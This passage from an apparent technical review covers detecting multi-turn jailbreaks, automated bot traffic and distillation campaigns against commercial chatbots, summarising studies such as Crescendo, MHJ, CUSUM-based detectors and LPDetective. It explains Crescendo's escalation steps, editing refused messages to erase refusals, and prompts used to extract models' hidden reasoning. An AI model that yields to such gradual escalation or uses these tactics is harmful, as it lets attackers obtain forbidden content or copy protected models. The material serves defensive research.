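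Operators learn more from how much effort it takes to break a system than from the share of old attacks it blocks. Anthropic's reports of hours and attempts partly measure this effort, but the figures depend on who was trying and what reward they expected.

Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak. It says it aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale. An attacker who needs thousands of attempts will probably set off many alarms, so the company can investigate accounts that do so repeatedly. To discourage coordinated attempts, it also charges for some requests that it refuses before giving any answer. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, based on how much a jailbreak adds to what other tools can do, how many tasks it works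 for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

Nasr and colleagues also consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, but found that adding more did not solve the underlying problem. Filtering the model's output may help more. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defence that relied on the model to protect confidential information eventually failed, the strongest after 247 to 277 rounds. An output filter let no confidential information through in 15,000 attacks. That result is for leaks, and a filter would have a harder time catching harmful advice, which can take many more forms.

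Since June, Anthropic has also kept all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that run across many requests. A classifier could miss these attacks if it judged each exchange separately.

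## Crescendo and the detection of gradual escalation

A classifier that scores one message at a time detects almost nothing in a multi-turn attack if no message openly asks for anything forbidden. (A turn is one message from the user and the chatbot's reply.) Detection software therefore has to score the whole conversation, but many honest conversations also become more specific and sensitive as they go on.

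### How Crescendo works

The best-known attack of this kind is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan of Microsoft introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). The user begins with a general question related to the goal, asks about something in the reply, and then gets the model to expand or rework what it just wrote. The user rarely has to name the goal, because the model supplies the sensitive wording and later messages only refer back to it. The researchers compare this to the foot-in-the-door technique from psychology, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

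The researchers measured the effect on Meta's Llama 2 with a mild goal, getting it to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They asked first about swearing in general, then about the word, and then for the paragraph. When they left out the first request, the chance that the model would agree to the second fell from 99.99% to 36%. The third request referred to the word only as "it". When they named the word instead, the chance of success fell from 99.9% to less than 1%. The vague wording that gets past a message filter therefore also makes the model more likely to comply.

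Working by hand, with at most four attempts per task, the researchers succeeded at nearly every task on the leading chatbots of the time. When a chatbot refused, they usually edited the refused message and sent it again. This removes the refusal from the history that the model reads, as does cutting off the end of a history stored in the browser. A detector that reads only the final conversation would therefore miss these refusals, but an operator who logs edited and deleted turns can still count them.

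### Attacks by programs and by people

Russinovich and colleagues also automated the attack. In their tool, GPT-4 read each reply and wrote the next message, other instances of GPT-4 judged progress, and the tool withdrew and rephrased any message the target refused. They ran it ten times on each of 50 tasks. At least one run succeeded on 49 tasks against GPT-4 and on all 50 against Gemini Pro. The average success rate was 56% against GPT-4 and 83% against Gemini Pro. The tool is now part of PyRIT, Microsoft's free toolkit for testing AI systems, so an attacker needs little skill to use the method. Researchers have since used PyRIT to generate thousands of attacks for testing detectors.

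In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced red-teamers attack models through an ordinary chat window. Up to three people tried each task, each had 30 minutes, and human reviewers and GPT-4o checked the results. The red-teamers succeeded on more than 70% of tasks against defences that had reported single-digit success rates for automated single-message attacks. About 92% of the successful attacks on these tasks took more than one turn.

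The researchers published 537 successful attacks, containing 2,912 user messages, as the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ) dataset. It is valuable because few other collections contain multi-turn attacks written by people. But it leaves out failed attempts, which an operator would also want to detect, and it doesn't include the chatbots' replies.

### A running total of suspicion

*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) shows why averaging message scores fails as a way to score a conversation. If every message scores 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 0.7, the average stays at 0.5 however many such messages the user sends. A total, unlike an average, can exceed the highest single score.

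Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, use a running total called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which statisticians developed in the 1950s to notice when a series of measurements has shifted. Let *r*ₜ be a classifier's estimate of the probability that turn *t* is part of an attack. The software converts it to log-odds:

Λₜ = ln(*r*ₜ / (1 − *r*ₜ))

It then subtracts κ, the average log-odds in harmless conversations, and adds the difference to the total:

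*G*ₜ = max(0, *G*ₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ), starting from *G*₀ = 0.

The software raises an alarm when *G*ₜ reaches a threshold *A*.

Suppose a filter blocks any message with a score of 50% or more. Harmless turns have average log-odds of −2.20 (a probability of 10%), and *A* is 3. The scores in this example are invented.

| Turn | User's message | Score | Added to the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
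| 1 | General question | 5% | −0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | Question about the reply | 12% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | Request for more detail | 20% | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| 4 | Narrower question | 27% | 1.20 | 2.22 |
| 5 | Request to rework the reply | 35% | 1.58 | 3.80 |
| 6 | Final request | 40% | 1.79 | 5.59 |

All six messages pass the filter, but the running total triggers an alarm on the fifth turn. If the model would give the forbidden answer on the sixth, the operator has one turn to act.

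The total never falls below zero, so an attacker can't offset later suspicious messages by starting with twenty harmless ones. A single odd message does little harm to an honest user, because one score of 30% adds 1.35 and the total tends to fall again if later turns score below the 10% baseline.

A steady score can still cause a false alarm. Suppose a toxicology student's messages all score 20% because of the subject. Each one adds 0.81, so the alarm sounds on the fourth turn even though nothing has escalated. The baseline should therefore come from harmless conversations on similar subjects. Yan and colleagues paired the attacks in their data with harmless conversations on the same topics so that their detector could not rely on topic alone.

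Their detector computes the risk scores from the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When the total is high but still below the threshold, a second network simulates how the conversation might continue with attacking messages and with harmless ones. If the attacking messages raise the total much more than the harmless ones do, the detector issues an alert early. On three test collections, its alerts came an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied, with a false positive rate of 6.6–8.0%. Five guardrails that evaluated each turn separately were late on average in every test.

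Corll's own method needs much less computation because it doesn't use a language model. It scores each message for suspicious phrases, takes the highest score, and adds to it according to the share of messages that match and the number of different tactics. If a conversation has four messages that each score 0.5 for the same tactic, its total is 0.5 + 0.45, or 0.95, which exceeds the threshold. The method caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations. However, nearly all the attacks were artificial conversations that Corll assembled from sentences in known jailbreaks. On a collection of Crescendo-style attacks, the method caught none, because their messages contained no suspicious phrases and so all scored zero.

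### Reading the messages in order

A running total also does not capture how messages relate to one another, for example when a user returns to a refused subject several turns later. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained at Zscaler, a security company, to recognise such patterns.

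The network's first level encodes each message separately as an embedding. The second level processes these embeddings in order, together with labels for who wrote each message, and can look back at individual words. This saves computation. For 24 messages of 256 tokens, comparing every token with every other takes 37.7 million comparisons per layer. Comparing tokens only within each message takes 1.6 million, and the second level adds relatively few.

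Hu and colleagues trained the network on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, of which 5,856 were attacks. It had an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the general models they tested.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level network | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Same first level, with embeddings averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
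| Llama 3.3 70B, reading only the latest four messages | 36.2% | 3.4% |

The comparison with averaging is the most informative because both detectors start from the same kind of message embeddings. Processing the embeddings in order, rather than averaging them, raised recall by more than 16 percentage points and reduced false alarms. Averaging dilutes a few suspicious messages among many harmless ones.

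The comparison with Claude is weaker evidence, because the network had trained on similar kinds of attack. About 55% of the attacks in the test were synthetic conversations that Hu and colleagues added to fill gaps in existing collections. They removed conversations that matched the training data, but generated attacks may still share a style. The test did not include MHJ.

The network also had each conversation up to the user's last message when it judged it, so the F1 score doesn't measure how early it would have raised an alarm. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, as in the earlier example, the network's precision would fall from 96% to about 3%.

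### The path of a conversation and the number of turns

Another approach treats a conversation as a path. Software computes an embedding for each message, which gives a series of points, and measures the shape of the line that joins them. If *v*₁ to *v*ₙ are the embeddings, the length of the path is

*L* = |*v*₂ − *v*₁| + |*v*₃ − *v*₂| + … + |*v*ₙ − *v*ₙ₋₁|

and the distance between its ends is *D* = |*v*ₙ − *v*₁|. The ratio *D*/*L* is close to 1 if the conversation moves steadily in one direction and close to 0 if it wanders or returns to where it began. An attacker who is steering towards a goal might be expected to leave a straighter path than someone who is chatting.

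In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) computed these and other measures for 7,525 automated Crescendo attacks on four models. About 70% of the attacks succeeded, and they trained classifiers to tell the successes from the failures. They report the AUC, which here is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

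The AUC was 0.991, but little of that was due to the path's shape. The attacking program stopped when it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, and otherwise continued to the limit of eight. A classifier could therefore do very well just by counting turns. When Ozmen and Majumdar removed the turn count from the data, the result hardly changed, because *L* grows with every message and served as a substitute for the count.

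Comparing only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long lowered the AUC to between 0.65 and 0.70. With only the first two turns, it was 0.61. Llama Guard 4, a Meta classifier for harmful content, did no better than guessing on the first four turns. The conversation's path therefore still carries a weak signal early enough to be useful.

Even this result has a narrow scope. The six-turn comparison included 2,926 conversations, of which 21.9%, or about 640, were successful attacks. There were more than 5,200 successes in total, so the comparison left out most of the quick ones. More importantly, every conversation in the study was an attack, so the experiment doesn't test whether the measures can distinguish an attacker from an honest user. They may still help predict whether an attack will work.

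The number of turns can distort any comparison of conversations. If the attacks in a test set average ten turns and the harmless chats average three, a detector can score well by flagging long conversations. On a real chatbot, it would then flag harmless long conversations and miss short attacks. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results both with and without matching conversations by length, since the difference shows how much of the performance depends on length. Hu and colleagues included 278 long harmless conversations in their test for this reason.

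### Real conversations are harder than artificial ones

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Masoudi and two co-authors, 2026) tested how much a detector's results depend on the harmless conversations in the test, using GradSafe, an existing method for single messages. GradSafe calculates a gradient, the set of changes to a model's parameters that would make the model more likely to begin its reply with "Sure". Harmful requests tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so the detector measures how closely a new message's gradient matches that direction.

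To apply the method to conversations, the researchers scored one user message at a time, groups of consecutive messages, or all of the messages together. If a conversation had several groups, they took the highest score. For attacks, they used the 537 from MHJ and 149 successful Crescendo attacks from PyRIT. For harmless conversations, they used 183 written by a language model and 2,000 real ones from WildChat, matched to the lengths of the MHJ attacks. The table gives the AUC for telling attacks from harmless conversations.

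| Attacks and harmless conversations | Model | One message | Three messages | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHJ and artificial | Llama 3.1 8B | – | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| MHJ and real | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Crescendo and real | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| MHJ and real | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The detector looks almost perfect on artificial conversations but mediocre on real ones. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the artificial conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones, so an operator who chose it from the artificial test would have turned away nearly everyone. The artificial conversations were polished chats about subjects like cooking and travel, mostly two turns long. The real ones, from WildChat, include emotional arguments, role-play and some jailbreak templates, which the researchers kept because an operator would receive them too.

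Crescendo attacks scored lower than ordinary conversations. Sheta and Masoudi attribute this to the attacks' neutral, formal wording and to the detector reading only the user's messages, while the harmful material appears in the replies. The number of turns may also have contributed, because the highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. The successful Crescendo attacks averaged 3.1 user messages, while 63% of the WildChat conversations had at least four.

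Good results on MHJ don't guarantee good results on Crescendo, because the two collections contain different kinds of attack. The red-teamers labelled each MHJ attack with its main tactic, and only 109 of the 537 attacks are in the category that relies on coaxing the model over several turns. Another 146 are direct requests, and 156 disguise the request, for example with unusual characters.

Adding more of the conversation made detection worse on Llama, probably because harmless messages diluted the signal, but helped slightly on Qwen. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports a larger benefit for a different detector. Using all the user's messages so far, instead of only the current one, cut its false positive rate from 51% to 22% and reduced missed attacks. The percentages are consistent with a test on only 82 harmless conversations,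 but the improvement is large. The benefit of reading the whole history therefore depends on how a detector combines the messages, and an operator has to test it for each detector and model.

The data used to set the threshold also matter for detectors designed for conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested several on about 1,000 harmless conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. One detector flagged 11.6% of them when its threshold was set on one version of the paper's benchmark, and 20% when it was set on a reworded version. Two others flagged none.

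### A model that considers two explanations

In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained the chatbot's own model to assess the conversation before every reply, whereas the detectors above run alongside the chatbot. The model first lists any of eleven signs of manipulation it finds, such as claims of authority, gradual escalation and splitting a task into harmless pieces. It then writes one innocent and one hostile explanation of what the user wants, and scores each for plausibility from 1 to 10. Finally, it gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5. At 1 or 2 it answers normally, at 3 it gives a limited answer, and at 4 or 5 it refuses.

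The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 4,000 attacks, 2,400 ordinary conversations, and 600 harmless ones that touched on sensitive subjects. They then ran seven kinds of automated multi-turn attack against it, two of which were not in the training data. On average, 14.5% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 74.9% on the original model and 31.4% on the best of the other defences, a reasoning model called STAIR. The two kinds missing from the training data succeeded about 20% of the time. Crescendo's success rate fell from 74.2% to 14.2%, although STAIR reduced it further, to 10.0%.

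STAIR's gain in safety came with many more refusals. On two collections of harmless questions that sound dangerous, it fully answered 44% and 62%, while TRACE answered 93% and 94%, about the same as the original model. But these collections contain only single prompts, so they don't test how a model treats an honest user whose questions become more alarming over six turns.

During attacks, the model flagged at least one sign of manipulation on 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns. In ordinary conversations, the rate stayed near zero. This suggests that TRACE responds to accumulated evidence, though ordinary conversations are an easy comparison for an escalation detector. Miah and colleagues tested the method only on attacks in English. They warn that an attacker who knows the eleven signs could avoid them or try to manipulate the written assessment itself.

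### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A detector that produces a score needs a threshold, and Sheta and Masoudi's results show how badly a threshold can fail on new conversations. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) chooses the threshold with a statistical method called conformal calibration. Under an assumption about where the attacks come from, this method guarantees that the detector will stop at least a chosen share of them in time.

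The operator collects known attacks in which someone has marked the first harmful reply. For each attack, the software records the highest suspicion score up to and including that reply. The detector checks each reply before the user sees it, so an alarm on the harmful reply is still in time. To stop a share γ of future attacks, an operator with *n* known attacks must set the threshold low enough to have stopped at least (*n* + 1)γ of them.

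Suppose nine known attacks have highest scores of 96, 91, 88, 83, 77, 70, 64, 58 and 31, and the operator wants to stop 80% of attacks. Since (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, the operator sets the threshold at the eighth-highest score, 58. The highest score of a new attack from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among all ten attacks. The new attack reaches the threshold if it ranks in the top eight, so the probability of stopping it is at least 80%.

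The guarantee holds however good or bad the scores are, even with few known attacks, but a small collection limits the catch rate the operator can usefully promise. To promise 95% with nine attacks, the threshold would have to catch 9.5 of the nine, so the operator would have to stop every conversation. A useful threshold at 95% requires at least 19 attacks.

The calculation assumes that the known and future conversations are exchangeable, which means any order of them is equally likely. Random samples from the same group of attackers meet this condition. The turns within a conversation don't have to be exchangeable, and in a Crescendo attack they aren't, because each message builds on the previous reply.

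Checking after every turn complicates the calculation because the detector gets many chances to raise an alarm, and the scores in one conversation depend on one another. An operator needs to know whether the whole attack will be stopped in time, but a threshold calibrated on single turns would only give a guarantee about a randomly chosen turn. Conf-Guard solves this by reducing each known attack to its highest score before the harmful reply, so that the entire series of checks counts as one observation. An alarm that comes only after the reply counts as a failure.

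Repeated checks still give harmless conversations more chances to exceed the threshold. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so a detector that stopped every conversation immediately would satisfy it. To reduce false alarms, Zhang and colleagues combined an existing classifier's score with a measure of how far each message or reply is from its five nearest neighbours in a collection of harmless ones.

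They compared detectors at thresholds that stopped 5% of harmless conversations. Between 3% and 13% of attacks written by language models got through. Of the human-written attacks in MHJ, 20% got through with a normal chatbot and 47% with one instructed to comply more readily. When the detector had to decide before the chatbot wrote a reply, about 60% of the human-written attacks got through with either chatbot. The researchers had to generate new replies to the MHJ messages, so some messages may not have followed naturally from the replies before them.

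New attack methods can break the assumption of exchangeability. When Zhang and colleagues calibrated the detector on some attack strategies and tested it on others, the promised rate held in most cases but not all. An attacker who learns from each stopped conversation also breaks the assumption, because the new attacks no longer come from the same distribution as the known ones.

Even without such learning, the guarantee applies to only one conversation at a time. If the detector stops exactly 90% of attacks and an attacker makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An operator therefore also has to limit repeated attempts, including those one person spreads over several accounts.

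### Students, novelists and other honest users

An innocent user's messages might be the same as an attacker's for several turns. A chemistry student may begin with the history of a poison, ask how it affects the body, and then ask why one compound is more dangerous than another. A novelist may ask for a scene about a burglary and then keep asking for more realism. Both conversations move steadily towards sensitive detail, and both users refer back to the model's earlier replies. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that prompts which look harmless alone can become effective attacks in a longer conversation.

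The user's final request is probably the best evidence of whether the escalation is malicious. A novelist's scene can be convincing without working instructions, and a student can understand a reaction without a procedure for carrying it out. If the user keeps asking to turn explanations into something directly usable, malicious intent becomes more likely. But these requests may come only near the end of the conversation, which is often too late for a detector that has to warn early. Some honest users, such as a security engineer testing their own network, also need usable instructions.

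Attackers often rephrase a refused request or approach it from another direction, but honest users do too, so this behavior is weaker evidence of an attack than it may seem. Hu and colleagues' training data include 4,657 attacks of this kind. *Useless but Safe?* (2026), a benchmark of harmless users whose requests a model has refused, includes simulated users who move to a related subject without explaining their purpose. A rule that treats every new approach after a refusal as an attack would flag these harmless users.

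The test sets contain some conversations like the student's and the novelist's, but few studies measure results on them separately. Hu and colleagues' 8,182 harmless conversations include 1,438 that are harder than ordinary chat, such as discussions of security testing and artificial conversations with the same structure as an attack. The 2.8% false positive rate is for all 8,182 conversations. If every false positive came from the harder ones, their rate would be about 16%.

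TRACE's 600 sensitive conversations come closer, because most of their questions become gradually more alarming before ending in a harmless request. But Miah and colleagues used them for training, and a language model wrote the earlier turns. WildChat has real users, including novelists, but nobody selected its conversations for gradual escalation. Corll found that role-play and creative writing caused many of his 121 false alarms in WildChat. These studies don't provide a reliable false positive rate for honest conversations that deepen.

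An operator can estimate a detector's false positive rate on gradually escalating conversations from its own logs. Staff could select conversations in which the suspicion score rises over several turns, read a sample and label the harmless ones. The share of these harmless conversations that the detector flags is more relevant to students and novelists than its false positive rate on all traffic, where most people ask one or two simple questions.

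Until that rate is known, the response to an alarm should be mild. *THRD* (2026) describes a defence that adds to the risk score when the score rises over consecutive turns and, after one refusal, refuses everything else in the conversation. This stops an attacker from trying again in the same chat, but a student whom it wrongly flags can't get an answer even to a harmless question. At a precision of 3%, the earlier rule for choosing a response would justify such a lockout only if the harm it prevented per attack was about 30 times the harm it caused per wrongly flagged user.

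A limited answer, such as the one TRACE gives at a risk score of 3, inconveniences an honest user much less. The operator can also use the alarm to trigger a stricter check, in which a classifier reads the next reply together with the conversation. The novelist would still get the burglary scene, and the check would block only a reply that contained working instructions.

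## Repeated prompts and coordinated accounts as signs of automation

A program can send a chatbot thousands of messages that each look like an ordinary customer's. A detector that judges one message or conversation at a time will probably miss it. The operator is more likely to notice the program by comparing the wording, timing and topics of many conversations, and the payment and network details of the accounts behind them.

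### Why a bot stands out only in bulk

Suppose a shop owner asks a chatbot to describe a desk lamp in 50 words, which is an ordinary request. If the same request arrives 4,000 times in a day with only the product changed, a program is almost certainly filling in a template, a fixed text with a gap for the part that varies.

Programs also tend to send messages at regular intervals. An operator can measure this by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between messages by their average. If an account's gaps are 60, 61, 59 and 60 seconds, the result is about 0.01. Someone who reads each answer before replying might leave gaps of 15, 140, 40 and 245 seconds, which gives 0.83. A bot's author can add random delays, but a group of accounts may still start and stop together.

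A narrow range of topics is weaker evidence of automation, because an account that sends only programming exercises could belong to a student. The pattern is harder to explain when two hundred accounts all send the same kind of exercise.

Software can also link accounts that share a payment card, a device or a network address. If accounts A and B share a card, and B and C share a device, all three go into one group even though A and C share nothing. The rule suggested for Instagram uses the same idea to put account changes on hold when they share a new email address. A shared network address can mislead, because everyone at a university may appear to use the same one.

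### How LPDetective finds templates

In *LPDetective* (2025), Luo, Shen and Wu of Peking University describe a way to find templates in a chatbot's logs. They consider an attacker who wants to use up the operator's computing power on a chatbot that requires no login, and who can change network addresses to get around per-visitor request limits. The method assumes that bots reuse the same or very similar phrases and sentence structures across many conversations, while people vary theirs.

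The software first groups messages by the sender's fingerprint, a set of technical features that helps to identify a visitor. Within each group, it measures how much every pair of messages differs:

*d* = lev(*s*₁, *s*₂) / max(|*s*₁|, |*s*₂|)

Here lev is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn one message into the other. The software divides it by the length of the longer message, so *d* is 0 for identical messages and 1 for completely different ones.

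Suppose these five invented messages are in the same group.

| | Message |
|---|---|
| 1 | Write a product description of 50 words in plain English, without emojis, for this item: lamp |
| 2 | Write a product description of 50 words in plain English, without emojis, for this item: sofa |
| 3 | Write a product description of 50 words in plain English, without emojis, for this item: desk |
| 4 | Can you help me write an advert for my sofa? |
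| 5 | What time do you close on Sunday? |

The first three messages have 93 characters each, and any two of them differ in four characters, so the distance between them is 4/93, or 0.04. The fourth is 49 characters shorter, so turning it into one of the first three takes at least 49 changes, which makes the distance at least 0.53. The fifth is even further from the first three, and at least 0.25 from the fourth.

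Next, the software sorts the messages into clusters. Each message starts as its own cluster, and the software keeps merging the two closest clusters. It defines the distance between two clusters as the largest distance between any message in one and any message in the other. Luo and colleagues stop merging at a distance of 0.05, which leaves messages 1, 2 and 3 together and the other two in clusters of their own.

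The software then compares the messages in a cluster, keeps the text they share and replaces the rest with ".*", a code that matches any text. It ignores very short matches, such as the "a" in both "lamp" and "sofa". The result is the pattern

Write a product description of 50 words in plain English, without emojis, for this item: .*

A later request about a bookcase would match this pattern immediately. To save time, the software uses keywords to look up the patterns that might match a new message and tests only those. Each match adds a risk weight, and the software can refuse the message when the total reaches 1.

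Finding templates this way requires no messages labelled "bot" or "human". But Luo and colleagues used labels to choose settings such as the 0.05 limit. Raising that limit to 0.3 lowered the F1 score on their main dataset from 0.94 to 0.76.

### Accuracy and running cost

The main test used 118,000 messages that people and bots sent to Microsoft's Bing Copilot on one day in March 2024. Microsoft classified 28.2% of them as coming from bots under its existing rules, which use signals such as mouse movements, false browser names and the reputation of network addresses. These signals don't depend on the messages' wording, so they are a fairly independent check, although they would miss any bot that imitated a browser well.

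For two smaller tests, engineers labelled 15,783 messages from WildChat and 28,412 conversations from ChatLog, another collection of ChatGPT conversations. The engineers may have used repetition to recognise the bots, which would favour a detector that looks for repetition.

The table compares LPDetective with two of the seven text classifiers in the study. XLNet, a language model, was the most accurate of the seven, and FastText was the fastest.

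| Method | F1, Bing Copilot | F1, WildChat | F1, ChatLog | Seconds per 1,000 Bing messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPDetective | 0.940 | 0.931 | 0.947 | 0.29 |
| XLNet | 0.865 | 0.851 | 0.859 | 52.4 |
| FastText | 0.725 | 0.708 | 0.719 | 1.5 |

At these speeds, checking ten million messages would take LPDetective about 49 minutes and XLNet about six days. Searching the logs for new templates takes more computation because the software compares every pair of messages in a group, which means about 50 million comparisons for a group of 10,000. However, the operator can run this search in the background.

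On the Bing messages, LPDetective had a recall of 93.4% and a precision of 94.6%, which implies a false positive rate of about 2.1%. Precision depends on the share of messages sent by bots, which was more than a quarter here. If bots had sent 1%, precision would have been about 31% at the same recall and false positive rate.

The test may also have been easier than real use. Luo and colleagues split the messages at random, so many templates in the test had probably already appeared in the messages that produced the patterns. A bot with a new template would go unnoticed until the next search of the logs. An attacker who changed fingerprints with every message could spread messages from the same template across many groups. When the researchers skipped the grouping step, the F1 score fell to 0.855.

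The most common template, used in 1,319 messages, was a request to translate example sentences into modern Chinese. Others were requests to rewrite articles or plan advertising for Amazon sellers. The content is harmless, and many of the senders may have just wanted free answers, like the developer who connected Chipotle's support bot to a coding tool, but the operator still has to pay for the computing.

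### Simple bots that keep a chatbot talking

A bot can run up these costs without using a language model. Howell's *LLM Chatbots Vulnerable to Simple Bot Manipulation* describes an experiment in which four very simple programs each exchanged 1,000 messages with a chatbot running on Llama 3.1 8B.

The first program asked over and over whether cheddar or Swiss was better on a cheeseburger. Within 20 exchanges, the chatbot was repeating a single word, and it later sent empty replies and error messages. The second sent random passages from *Star Trek* scripts, and the chatbot gave 1,000 different replies. It also gave 1,000 different replies to the third, which put random words into ready-made questions and often borrowed a noun from the chatbot's last reply. The fourth kept asking what the chatbot meant by some part of its last reply. The chatbot always answered, but began to repeat itself occasionally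 after about 700 exchanges.

The chatbot took between 50,000 and six million times as long to produce a message as the simple programs did. If the chatbot needed ten seconds for a reply, a program would need at most 0.0002 seconds. One cheap computer could therefore keep a very large number of chatbot conversations going.

Long conversations make the imbalance worse, because the model receives the earlier messages again at every turn. If each exchange adds *m* tokens and the operator sends the whole history every time, *n* exchanges require the model to read

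*m*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *mn*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens. With 200 tokens per exchange, 1,000 exchanges come to about 100 million tokens. Sending only the latest 20 exchanges would reduce this to about 4 million. Storing the model's earlier calculations can also cut the cost, and a limit on the number of turns would inconvenience few customers.

The experiment used one small model on a laptop, so it doesn't show how a commercial chatbot would respond. Howell also notes that attackers have simpler ways to overwhelm an online service.

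A person would have left these conversations early, but the model had no instruction to stop when its partner made no sense. An operator can add a separate check for this. Software that looks for repetition would catch the cheeseburger question and the repeated "what do you mean". It would probably catch the ready-made questions too, if there were few of them. The *Star Trek* passages don't follow a template, but they have little to do with the chatbot's previous reply, so comparing the embeddings of each reply and the next message should reveal them. Neither check would prove that the partner is a bot, since a confused or very young user may also write nonsense. Nonsense can also expose a chatbot posing as a person, because a person would soon give up on the conversation.

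### Campaigns to copy a model's abilities

Companies that sell access to their models also face automated querying for distillation, in which someone trains a competing model on the answers. The reasoning a model writes before its answer is particularly useful for this. Google and Anthropic normally show users only a summary of that reasoning, so many of the prompts try to make the model reveal the full text.

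Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts to Google's Gemini models. The prompts included an instruction to reason in the user's language. They covered many kinds of tasks, and Google concluded that the senders wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning, but it doesn't explain which signals they used. Google also has defences that can make Gemini's answers less useful for training another model.

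Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Others had Claude grade answers, which provides another kind of training data.

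Anthropic describes all the signals discussed above. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. One typical prompt, for Claude to act as an expert data analyst, was harmless in itself, but hundreds of accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times. Anthropic traced the campaigns to particular companies through network addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

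Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes larger campaigns. The periods in the table differ, and some of the account counts cover only part of a campaign.

| Company, according to Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
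| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

Alibaba's campaign should have been the easiest to notice. At its peak it sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or up to about 860 per account, one every 100 seconds around the clock. Its software also added the same prompt to each request to have Claude write out its reasoning before the answer.

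Another company first tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the reasoning. Claude or its safeguards rejected most of them, but the company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. An operator who notices a series of rejected requests like this could respond before the larger campaign begins.

Banning accounts one at a time achieved little. After the bans reported in February, new accounts appeared within hours, according to Just Security. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a set of accounts and act against them together. It also blocks requests that its classifiers flag as extraction, and asks some users to prove their identity.

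In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of harvested data by about 90–99%. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) adds that the classifiers' false positive rate is below 0.1%, but that customers may have to pay for requests that Anthropic wrongly blocks. If the rate applies to each request, a service with 100 million harmless requests a day could wrongly block up to 100,000 of them.

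OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, reports a similar attack that began in early July and aimed to extract the protected reasoning of the company's models. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) says the campaign involved more than 15,000 accounts. OpenAI attributed part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out.

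All these counts come only from the companies whose models were targeted, and outsiders can't check them against the logs. The companies also have a stake in the subject. Anthropic, for example, uses its findings to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, make similar accusations in a joint advisory (2026), but it doesn't independently confirm the companies' figures.

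### Spreading the work over many accounts

Many older detectors for model copying look for a single account that sends unusual queries. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes that two of the best known, PRADA and SEAT, assume that one account carries out the whole attack. If an attacker spreads the queries across 50 accounts, each account may look ordinary.

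*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested whether an operator could still detect such a group from its messages alone, without payment or network details. The experiment added 50 attacking accounts to real weekly traffic from WildChat. Together they sent about 1,640 messages a week, roughly 33 each, so none stood out by volume.

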